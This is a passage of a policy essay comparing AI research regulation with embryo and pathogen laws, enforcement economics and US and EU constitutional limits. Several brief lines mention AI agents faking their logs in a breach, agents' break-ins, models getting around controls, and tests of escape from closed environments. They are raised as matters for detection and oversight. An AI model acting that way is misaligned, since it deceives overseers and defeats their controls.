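British law on embryo research applies to everyone, whoever funds the work. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. Its members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, but in 1984 most recommended permitting research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the axis of the future body, appears at about that point. Warnock wanted the limit set in days because everybody can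 count them.

Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Each research project needs a licence from a special regulator, and no licence can permit anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act assumes this has happened by the end of the fourteenth day, not counting time in a freezer. The regulator's inspectors can compare the date when an embryo's development began with the date when staff ended the experiment. Breaking the limit carries up to ten years in prison.

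The statute is carefully drafted because it includes both the streak, which lawmakers cared about, and a limit in days, which they used as a proxy for it. A researcher can't keep an embryo past the day limit by claiming that it developed slowly, and must stop before the limit if the streak appears early.

The limit hardly restricted researchers for 25 years, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for 14 days. Then, in 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In November 2024 the British regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which would require a new law. A limit that was easy to accept when lawmakers chose it may be harder to defend once it blocks work that scientists can do.

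Scientists can also now build structures from stem cells that closely resemble early embryos. The Act doesn't treat these as embryos, so the 14-day limit doesn't apply. British researchers drew up a voluntary code in 2024 instead. SB 27 has the same weakness if a model just under the compute threshold has abilities similar to those of models above it.

In one respect, though, the British law is much easier to judge than any rule on AI. Parliament objected to embryo research itself after day 14, so a laboratory that stops by then has done what the law is for. A compute cap is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, but staying under the cap might not reduce that risk.

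### Access to dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that no law stopped him from owning them. He eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud for lying to the supplier. A 1996 law led to rules that made laboratories register before they sent or received certain pathogens, but not if they only kept them. After someone killed five people by posting anthrax spores in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but the list it got was probably incomplete.

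Congress closed this gap with laws in 2001 and 2002. Anyone who possesses a listed pathogen or toxin must now register, secure the material and accept inspections, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, carried out 196 inspections in 2024. At the end of that year it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people, down from more than 400 organisations and 13,171 people at the end of 2012. The decline probably leaves fewer opportunities for theft, although some of it may reflect changes to the list.

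In 2010, Beatrice Dias and three co-authors published the best-known study of how these rules affected research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared the counts with research funding. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
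| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and her co-authors concluded that research on the regulated organisms had become two to five times as expensive. Papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the rules did not cause all of the increase. Dividing by the control's rise leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

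Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research or the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Funding also surged after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly gets much more money may well produce fewer papers per dollar, especially if some of the money goes to buildings or vaccine development.

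Interviews support the view that the rules caused at least part of the increase. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some researchers interviewed for the study said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. An army virologist said that getting into a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. Under the rules, the number of papers still rose, more institutions took part and new scientists joined, though many of them soon left.

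The study measured papers and money, so it can't show whether the controls made anyone safer. The programme's incident reports are the best direct evidence. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases, and reported no thefts. In 2024 they reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. None of those releases made anyone ill.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. There are no comparable figures from before the controls, so nobody knows how many thefts to expect without them. Some thefts may also go undetected. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that someone could take a minute amount of a microbe and grow a large quantity from it, without changing the number of vials in the freezer. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax attacks to an army scientist who was authorised to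 work with anthrax, and a criminal record check is unlikely to stop someone like that.

Inspections have missed serious mistakes too. In 2015 a private laboratory discovered that an army facility had sent it live anthrax that was supposed to be dead. The facility had been sending live spores to dozens of laboratories for about a decade.

The National Research Council accepted that an absence of attacks can't show whether the rules worked or the threat was exaggerated, and called for an independent evaluation with its own budget. Six years later, Morse found that many claims about harm from the rules were still based on anecdotes.

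### What carries over to AI

Enforcing rules through research funding is attractive because a government can do it without a new statute and adjust the conditions as evidence arrives. It works on universities because they can't easily replace the money, but frontier developers rely on private investment and sales. If a developer earned $30 billion a year, including $600 million from federal contracts (invented figures), losing the contracts would cost it 2 per cent of its revenue. Conditions on research grants would mainly bind academics, who do little frontier training.

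Biotechnology companies followed the 1976 guidelines even though they didn't need the funding that depended on compliance, which gives some hope for voluntary agreements such as the White House accord. But those guidelines soon loosened, so complying became easier each year. Companies would find it harder to keep to the accord if new evidence showed that AI was more dangerous and the accord's terms had to become stricter.

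The contrast between the 14-day embryo limit and the gain-of-function policies suggests that a rule based on counting is easier to enforce than one based on judgement. Of the limits proposed for AI, the internal use delay is the most like the embryo limit, because an inspector can count days from the last change to a model's weights. A research compute cap requires agreement on what counts as research and how to measure it. Both AI limits are less stable than the embryo limit, because embryos develop at the same speed every year, while 60 days of AI research may achieve far more in 2028 than in 2027.

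The drawbacks of a rule will probably be easier to measure than its benefits, as they were for anthrax research. Opponents of an AI law could soon cite delayed products and higher spending, but its supporters would have only the absence of disasters as evidence. Lawmakers can reduce this imbalance by collecting data before the main limits take effect. For instance, SB 27's reports could start several months before its cap and include attempts to steal model weights and cases in which a model got around its controls.

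The small number of frontier developers and very large data centres makes inspection easier. A programme that manages 196 inspections a year could visit each of five companies every fortnight. But the small number also makes the rule harder to evaluate. Dias could use an unregulated bacterium as a control, and the regulator in Gujarat could compare two groups of factories. With five developers, all under the same law and all changing quickly, there is no good comparison group.

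Because a model's weights can be copied, they resemble a microbe more than plutonium. A thief can take a complete copy and leave the original in place, so a register of copies can miss the theft, just as a count of vials can. The National Research Council's remedy for microbes was to control and record who has access, when and for what purpose, and this should work just as well for weights. Destroying weights is harder to prove than destroying a culture, which heat reliably kills, because a company can't easily show that it has deleted every copy of a file.

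In one way, access controls ought to work better for frontier models than for anthrax. Morse notes that people with some training can isolate many of the listed pathogens from nature, so securing laboratory supplies only partly limits access. The controls help most with something like smallpox, which no longer circulates. An unreleased frontier model is similar, because only its developer has copies. That advantage lasts until someone steals the weights or another company publishes an equally capable model.

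## How would breaches be found and punished, and would research move elsewhere?

A company tempted to break a rule can compare the gain with the expected loss, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 30 per cent chance of getting caught and faces a $1 million fine. Its expected loss is $300,000. If skipping a required test gets a model into use a month early and gains the developer $50 million, the fine would have to be about $167 million ($50 million ÷ 0.3) for the expected loss to equal the gain.

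That assumes the state wins every case. If it won only half, the fine would have to be $333 million. Better detection would lower the fine needed, to $83 million if the chance of getting caught were 60 per cent and conviction were certain.

In this formula, doubling the chance of detection deters exactly as much as doubling the fine. In practice, detection probably matters more. Curl and Rozenshtein cite crime research finding that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and they suggest that monitoring may be a better investment than higher maximum fines. Companies presumably calculate more carefully than individual offenders do, so the finding may apply to them only in part. Even so, a legislature is unlikely to approve a $167 million fine for one missed test.

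### Alternatives to a fixed fine

A daily fine grows with the length of the breach. At $1 million a day and a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine passes $50 million after 167 days. That would deter a developer from failing to keep logs indefinitely, but the expected fine for a week's forbidden use of a model would be only $2.1 million. A Senate bill that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 proposes fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A single violation lasting a whole year would cost at most about $91 million, or an expected $27 million at the same chance of detection. Daily fines are more useful once a company has been caught, because they give it a reason to stop quickly.

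Fines based on revenue grow with the company. Three per cent of $30 billion in revenue is $900 million, which would easily deter the $50 million breach. Three per cent of $500 million is only $15 million, and a laboratory funded by investors, with little revenue, might owe almost nothing. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead based penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum was 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million, whatever the company's revenue.

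If a judge orders a developer to stop using a model, the company can't just pay a fine as a business expense and carry on. But the order can't undo what the developer's researchers have already learned from the model, so a fine is still needed for the period before the order.

Lawmakers can also make individuals liable. An early draft of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required some developers to have their chief technology officer, or someone more senior, certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Shareholders pay a company's fine, but the officer would personally risk prison for a false certificate, which is a strong reason to ask the engineers for proof. Legislators removed the perjury penalty before they passed the bill. Because perjury requires a knowingly false statement, such a penalty could also tempt an officer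 not to ask. A better certificate would list the checks the officer made before signing.

### What the enacted laws threaten

| Law | Highest penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California), in force | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, amended (New York), from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general |
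| SB 315 (Illinois), from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The state penalties are too small to deter a profitable breach by themselves. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million penalty would not outweigh a $50 million gain. A court might count several violations in one episode, but the statutes don't specify how to count them. New York's original penalties were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster. The superseded text, in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), also let the attorney general seek a court order, while the replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), mentions only monetary penalties.

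All three states reserve these penalties for large developers. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, too little to count as large, must report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The attorney general would have to try another statute, such as California's general law against unfair business practices.

New York and Illinois have a separate fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register or giving false information when registering. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, less than many AI researchers' salaries.

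New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California does not, but only its attorney general can seek the penalties. Employees there can sue over retaliation. If they show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Otherwise, enforcement depends on one official in each state, who may lack money or interest. Letting the public sue would help less than it does with ordinary products, because a breach in a laboratory may injure nobody until it contributes to a disaster.

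European fines are much larger. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and only after hearing its side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. This is good drafting, because if the fine for silence were small, a company that faced a large fine for a breach would stay silent.

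The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, or even recall it, "in extreme cases", its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Taking a model off the market would hurt sales but wouldn't necessarily stop the developer from using it for research.

### What could give a breach away?

Most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. The software that allocates chips in a data centre can record who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An inspector can test whether those logs are complete by comparing the chip-hours they record with the total available. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the logs account for 190 million, the missing 26 million would be enough for a training run of almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming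 that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The gap might not be a breach, because chips break down or sit idle between jobs, but electricity records would help to show whether they were idle.

Logs are much less informative about an experiment's purpose, because a test of a new training method can look just like an exercise in teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. Logs can also be false. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their logs, so developers should send a copy of each log to a system that neither their researchers nor their models can alter.

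Cloud providers keep billing records that the customer can't edit. According to LegiPlex, which tracks legislation, a version of SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to adopt procedures for assessing customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. These records and checks could expose a large training run that a developer had hidden from the state. They would probably miss small experiments spread across several providers, and they would not detect work in a developer's own data centre.

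Inspectors can learn more about the purpose of the work by reading project plans, code and messages between researchers. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and get access to a model, including its source code. The powers Christoph describes don't include unannounced visits, so a developer has time to decide what to hand over. Officials are also unlikely to ask for files on a project they have never heard of. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office questioned the two companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins were insufficient.

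Employees can tell the regulator that the project exists. They can also reveal intent, for instance that a manager told them to label ordinary research as safety work. But automation reduces the number of witnesses. If one engineer supervising a thousand agents replaces ten engineers running an experiment, there is one possible informant instead of ten. The agents' written records could partly make up for this if the law required developers to keep them.

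These methods work best together. If a check of the logs had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach and staff reports independently had the same chance, the combined chance would be 51 per cent. The fine needed to deter the $50 million breach would fall from $167 million to $98 million. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a company willing to falsify its logs would also keep the project to a few trusted people.

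### Staff and powers

In the EU, the AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units most involved in enforcement, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

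Finding the right people may be harder than paying for them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office had attracted some strong researchers but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering their laws. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's final text both divide that cost among the companies. An office of 50 people at $300,000 each (invented figures) would cost $15 million a year. Split equally among five developers, that is $3 million each, or 0.3 per cent of a $1 billion research budget.

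Such an office would need engineers who can read a cluster's logs, security specialists who can reconstruct a break-in, and former researchers who can tell when a project's label is implausible. It would also need the power to enter a developer's premises without notice, require it to preserve records, question its staff in private, test its internal models and ask a court for an urgent order. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services none of these powers, although the attorney general can subpoena records under other state law.

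The speed of enforcement matters too. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of getting its powers, but didn't fine it until December 2025, two years later. A frontier developer could replace its best model several times in that period.

### Where the research could go

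A researcher in San Francisco can run an experiment on chips in Texas, so a state rule based on where the chips are would be easy to avoid. New York and Illinois instead require large developers to register if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state. A company that moved its laboratory away but kept its customers there would probably still have to register. This approach works less well for limits on research itself, because a developer could do the restricted work elsewhere and sell the finished model in the state. A federal law would remove that option. For now, states are acting alone, and Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

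Leaving the country is harder. Frontier training needs enormous data centres, and most of the known ones are in the United States. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data set and China about 15 per cent. They estimated that the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and the shares may have changed since. The supply of chips is even more concentrated, and the United States requires export licences to send advanced ones to many countries. The federal government could therefore attach safety conditions to the licences for a new data centre abroad. State governments cannot do this, and the conditions would do little about chips that are already overseas.

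Small experiments can move much more easily. Martin Cline could take his gene therapy abroad because he needed only two patients and a willing hospital. A few researchers with some rented chips could test a new training method almost anywhere, and a better method can later make large training runs more effective. Nobody yet knows how often researchers would move such experiments abroad.

Research could also move to smaller domestic firms. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that when a market is easy to enter, rules that bind only established companies may shift activity to less scrupulous ones. Training a frontier model is too expensive for most newcomers, so this shift is a bigger problem for research on methods than for training the largest models.

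Companies can stay where they are and change how they work. Curl and Rozenshtein note that after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Chinese firms such as DeepSeek developed capable models that needed less computing power. A research compute cap would create a similar incentive to use less. But developers already have that incentive because computing power is expensive, so the cap would strengthen it, and some of the same discoveries would be made without a cap.

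The effect of leakage depends on where the research goes. In the earlier worked example, the covered developers accounted for 0.8 percentage points of annual risk, and the rule removed 0.14 points. If about 15 per cent of their research moved to uncovered developers who were twice as dangerous, the benefit would disappear. If the new developers were no more dangerous than the old ones, the rule would lose some of its effect but would not increase the risk.

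### Would limits at home help rivals abroad?

The most common objection to limiting American research is that China would benefit. According to this argument, a limit would slow the companies it covers but not their foreign rivals, so the American lead would shrink or disappear. The most powerful systems would then belong to a government that might be less careful with them or use them against other countries.

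The strength of this objection depends on the duty. Filing a report or keeping a log takes almost no time away from research. The AI Futures Project estimates that delaying internal use by 60 to 90 days would slow progress by a few months, and that a 15 per cent cap on research compute would slow it by about a year. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese companies didn't slow down at all, American companies would lose a large part of that lead under the delay and could lose all of it under the cap.

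Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too to some extent, but DeepSeek's methods show that they also make progress of their own. A delay on internal use could even help them, because a foreign laboratory could buy access to a new model and use it for AI research before the developer's own researchers could.

China's shortage of advanced chips is a stronger reply, because a rival needs computing power to take full advantage of an American slowdown. The shortage limits China only while export controls hold and better methods don't make up for the missing chips.

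Another reply is that a lead is worth little if someone can steal it. A rival that copied the weights of the best American model would catch up in a day, so requiring developers to protect their weights also protects the country's position. But this argument supports security duties, not a cap on research.

An agreement with China would answer the objection most directly, if each side could check that the other was complying. Checking would be hardest for small experiments. Until then, a legislature could make its limits conditional. For example, a cap on research compute might lapse if a foreign model came within three months of the best American one. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were, so the government would need to run the comparison itself.

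## Which constitutional and legal limits must such a rule survive?

A company that can't easily move its research abroad can still challenge a rule in court. A judge can strike down a whole law or a single clause, and can suspend either while the case continues. Mark and Scher examine these risks for two American policies: approval of AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. They think both policies could survive if Congress drafts them carefully, but some of the cases they cite support that conclusion less firmly than they suggest.

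### Secrecy for research papers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts presume that a prior restraint, which blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards, is unconstitutional. A law that made researchers keep a new training method secret would be a "classic" prior restraint, according to Mark and Scher, and would face the strictest test.

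In the leading case, from 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw their test from this case. To block publication, the government must show that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only two of the nine justices signed the opinion containing those words, but another justice's version was at least as strict, so a drafter should plan for this test. Few AI papers would meet it. A better training method does harm only if someone has the chips to use it, trains a dangerous model and then misuses it or loses control of it.

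Nuclear research is the best precedent for secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, revised in 1954, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever produces it. A private physicist's calculations can therefore be "born secret", meaning secret from the moment they are written. In March 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works.

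In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal district judge in Wisconsin conceded that a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it could help a medium-sized country build the bomb faster. He thought the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case was that Congress had passed a specific statute. He also reasoned that a court could later correct a wrongful ban on the article, while wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

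Supporters of secrecy for AI research could use the same reasoning, since a paper on training methods might also save a rival months of failed experiments. But this was one trial court's decision, and the government dropped the case after another newspaper published the information. The judge also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher concede that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

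The Act would also be hard to copy because atomic weapons are a fairly narrow subject, and building one takes materials that few people can get. A rule restricting "all data concerning the design of capable AI" would cover much of computer science, including university courses, and a student can test some of it on rented chips. Congress would need a short list of restricted methods and a quick way to remove methods from it. The 1954 revision is a partial model, because it required officials to release data that posed no "undue risk".

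### The encryption case

Computer code is harder to classify than a research paper, because it both explains an idea and makes a machine do something. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence, so he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, can be expression, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the president, and no court could review the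 result.

Mark and Scher write that the court rejected the idea that object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is speech. They compare a model's weights to object code and conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. But the court stated in a footnote that it had "no opinion" on object code, so the case doesn't support their conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, since people don't discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers.

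The decision isn't binding either. Mark and Scher attribute this to the government withdrawing the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives a different history. At the government's request, a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the trial court, which ended it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing, a sufficient personal stake to sue. Lawyers can still borrow the panel's reasoning.

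A newer Third Circuit ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), gives regulators some help. The case concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the court accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company hadn't shown that its own code was expressive. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, a developer would have to explain what its weights express and to whom, while a scientist who wants to publish a paper would not face that problem.

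### Why approval of models may be easier to defend

If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release it is a prior restraint. But courts have upheld licensing of speech when the law limits officials' discretion. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed deadline and quick review by a judge. It also required the censor to go to court and prove that the film was unlawful. Judges disagree about whether this last requirement applies to every licence.

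The Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models could have much the same defects as the encryption rules. A statute could avoid them by setting a clear standard, a deadline and a way to appeal.

The burden of proof is a more serious difficulty. Mark and Scher want developers to show that a model is safe, but they also advise requiring the government to justify a refusal. When tests are inconclusive, the first principle would block the release and the second would allow it. One solution is to require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, then give the agency 30 days to persuade a court that the results justify blocking the release. For internal use, the statute could put the whole burden on the developer, because letting a model launch training runs communicates nothing to the public.

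How strictly a court reviews the rule can also depend on what the tests measure. A court might apply strict scrutiny to a required test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, because the result depends on what the model's words mean. The rule would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A test of whether the model can escape from a closed environment is different because it measures conduct.

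Mark and Scher think a rule against weapons assistance could survive a constitutional challenge. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But that ban left everyone free to speak independently of the groups, while blocking a model's release affects all its potential users. The case therefore supports requiring a safeguard against weapons questions more strongly than it supports keeping the whole model off the market.

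A company that loses a licence can also argue that the procedure was unfair. The Constitution normally entitles it to notice and a hearing first, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food before hearing from the owner, so an immediate suspension with a hearing a few days later would probably survive a legal challenge. Mark and Scher also suggest licences that lapse unless renewed, so that a developer can't claim a permanent right to one.

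### Can a law make companies publish safety plans?

Freedom of speech includes a right not to speak, so a developer could challenge SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework as compelled speech. The result would depend largely on which test the court chose. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under this test, a government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in commercial speech if they are reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive when courts apply it, according to Lawfare.

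According to Swift (2026), xAI's case against California is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. It concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data in general terms. xAI likens this information to the secret formula for Coca-Cola. S.T.O.P. (2026), a group that opposes surveillance, explains that the law's defenders compare it to an ingredient label. The trial judge refused to suspend the law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* reports that he used the *Zauderer* test. In late July, the Ninth Circuit was about to consider xAI's appeal.

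Even if California wins, a safety framework is less like an ingredient label than a list of data sources is, because it includes a company's opinions about which catastrophes are plausible and how much risk is acceptable. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California laws that required companies to give such opinions. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments went only to the attorney general, on request, so courts may block a reporting requirement even if the reports are confidential.

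Both of those laws concerned companies' views of other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares Illinois's similar law to securities disclosure, because the law doesn't let the state decide which models or outputs are good. Most of SB 53 would therefore probably survive. Duties to report facts, such as test results, incidents and computing power, are the safest. A drafter should ask what the company does about a risk and let it describe the risk in its own words.

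Developers could also argue that the state must compensate them because publication destroys the value of their trade secrets. SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets, and LawAI describes this provision as a safety valve against such claims.

### What an agency needs

A federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it can restrict AI research. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

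Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed existing laws in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and concluded that they could not support a full licensing system. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order relied on, lets the president demand information from companies, but it is a doubtful basis for stopping them from releasing a model. Bullock and colleagues thought export controls would probably be used further, and they were in June 2026.

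Congress can supply the authority by naming the powers it grants. "The Secretary may limit the share of computing power that a covered developer uses for frontier research" would leave much less room to dispute the Secretary's authority than "The Secretary may promote safe AI research," which would probably be challenged in court. Congress should also state the limit's purpose and what the Secretary must consider when setting it.

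The agency must follow a lawful procedure and explain its decisions. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside a federal agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency hadn't justified it properly. An AI agency that changed a threshold would need to publish evidence for the new number and answer the main objections.

Review and public comment can take 210 to 240 days for a significant rule, not counting the time needed to write the rule and respond to comments. The White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing the draft, public comment usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and the office can then spend another 90 days on the final version. A developer that adopted a new internal model every two months would go through about four in that period. An agency also needs clearance to send standard questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark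 and Scher say clearance can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI rules from the budget office's review and from advance public comment. Agencies can already skip comment for "good cause", but courts interpret that exception narrowly. A full exemption would be fast, but outsiders would lose a chance to catch mistakes before a rule takes effect. Congress could instead let the agency issue a rule that takes effect at once and lapses after six months unless the agency has consulted the public and confirmed it. The statute would also need to waive the clearance the agency must get before sending questions to developers.

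These federal doctrines don't govern California's Office of Emergency Services, but the state has its own rules on how agencies make regulations. SB 27 would need to provide for quick changes if the office is to adjust research caps every quarter.

### State laws and federal power

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption, but it has not yet done so for the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

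The draft Great American AI Act would go further by overriding state laws on model development for three years. Newsweek notes that some of the duties in California's new bills might conflict with it. SB 27's research cap would be an obvious candidate for override. Ordinary labour and consumer laws would be less threatened because they don't specifically regulate models. A state that wanted its whistleblower protections to survive could therefore extend them to employees in every industry.

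ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a narrow override of state law, but only alongside strong federal rules, and would have courts resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. Requiring federal rules first seems right, because an override without them would leave nobody regulating the research. The three federal bills from late 2026 avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

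Companies can also argue that one state may not regulate conduct in others. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised almost all the pigs. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if it affects conduct elsewhere.

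That decision gives SB 27 only limited support, because the pork law applied to sales in California, while a research cap could govern an experiment in Texas that never leads to a sale. California could apply the cap only to computing power that staff in the state direct, but a company could then move those staff elsewhere. It could instead ban the sale in California of models developed in breach of the cap. This would be closer to the pork law, but it wouldn't cover models that a company keeps for itself.

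The state should also put each limit in a separate section and provide that the others remain in force if a court strikes one down. In Bernstein's case, the panel refused to edit the export rules line by line to save their lawful parts.

### European law

EU legislation has to be proportionate. A measure must be suited to its aim and go no further than necessary, and its burdens must not outweigh its benefits. Courts give legislators considerable freedom on technical questions. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though scientists hadn't proved that the drug endangered people. But the court held that a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough to justify a ban.

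The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and protects academic freedom. Legislators can limit these rights only by law, and the limits must be proportionate and respect the essence of the rights. The Court of Justice enforced academic freedom in 2020, when it ruled against Hungary over conditions that had driven Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest.

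Under these tests, the EU would have to explain why a research cap was necessary if a waiting period or compulsory testing would work as well. It could strengthen its case by assessing those alternatives first, exempting small university experiments and setting a date to review the cap. The AI Act's research exemptions go much further than the Charter requires. A ban on publishing methods would be harder to justify than a cap, because sharing results is central to academic freedom.

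### Two clauses compared

Suppose Congress wants to slow the spread of more efficient training methods. It could restrict publication:

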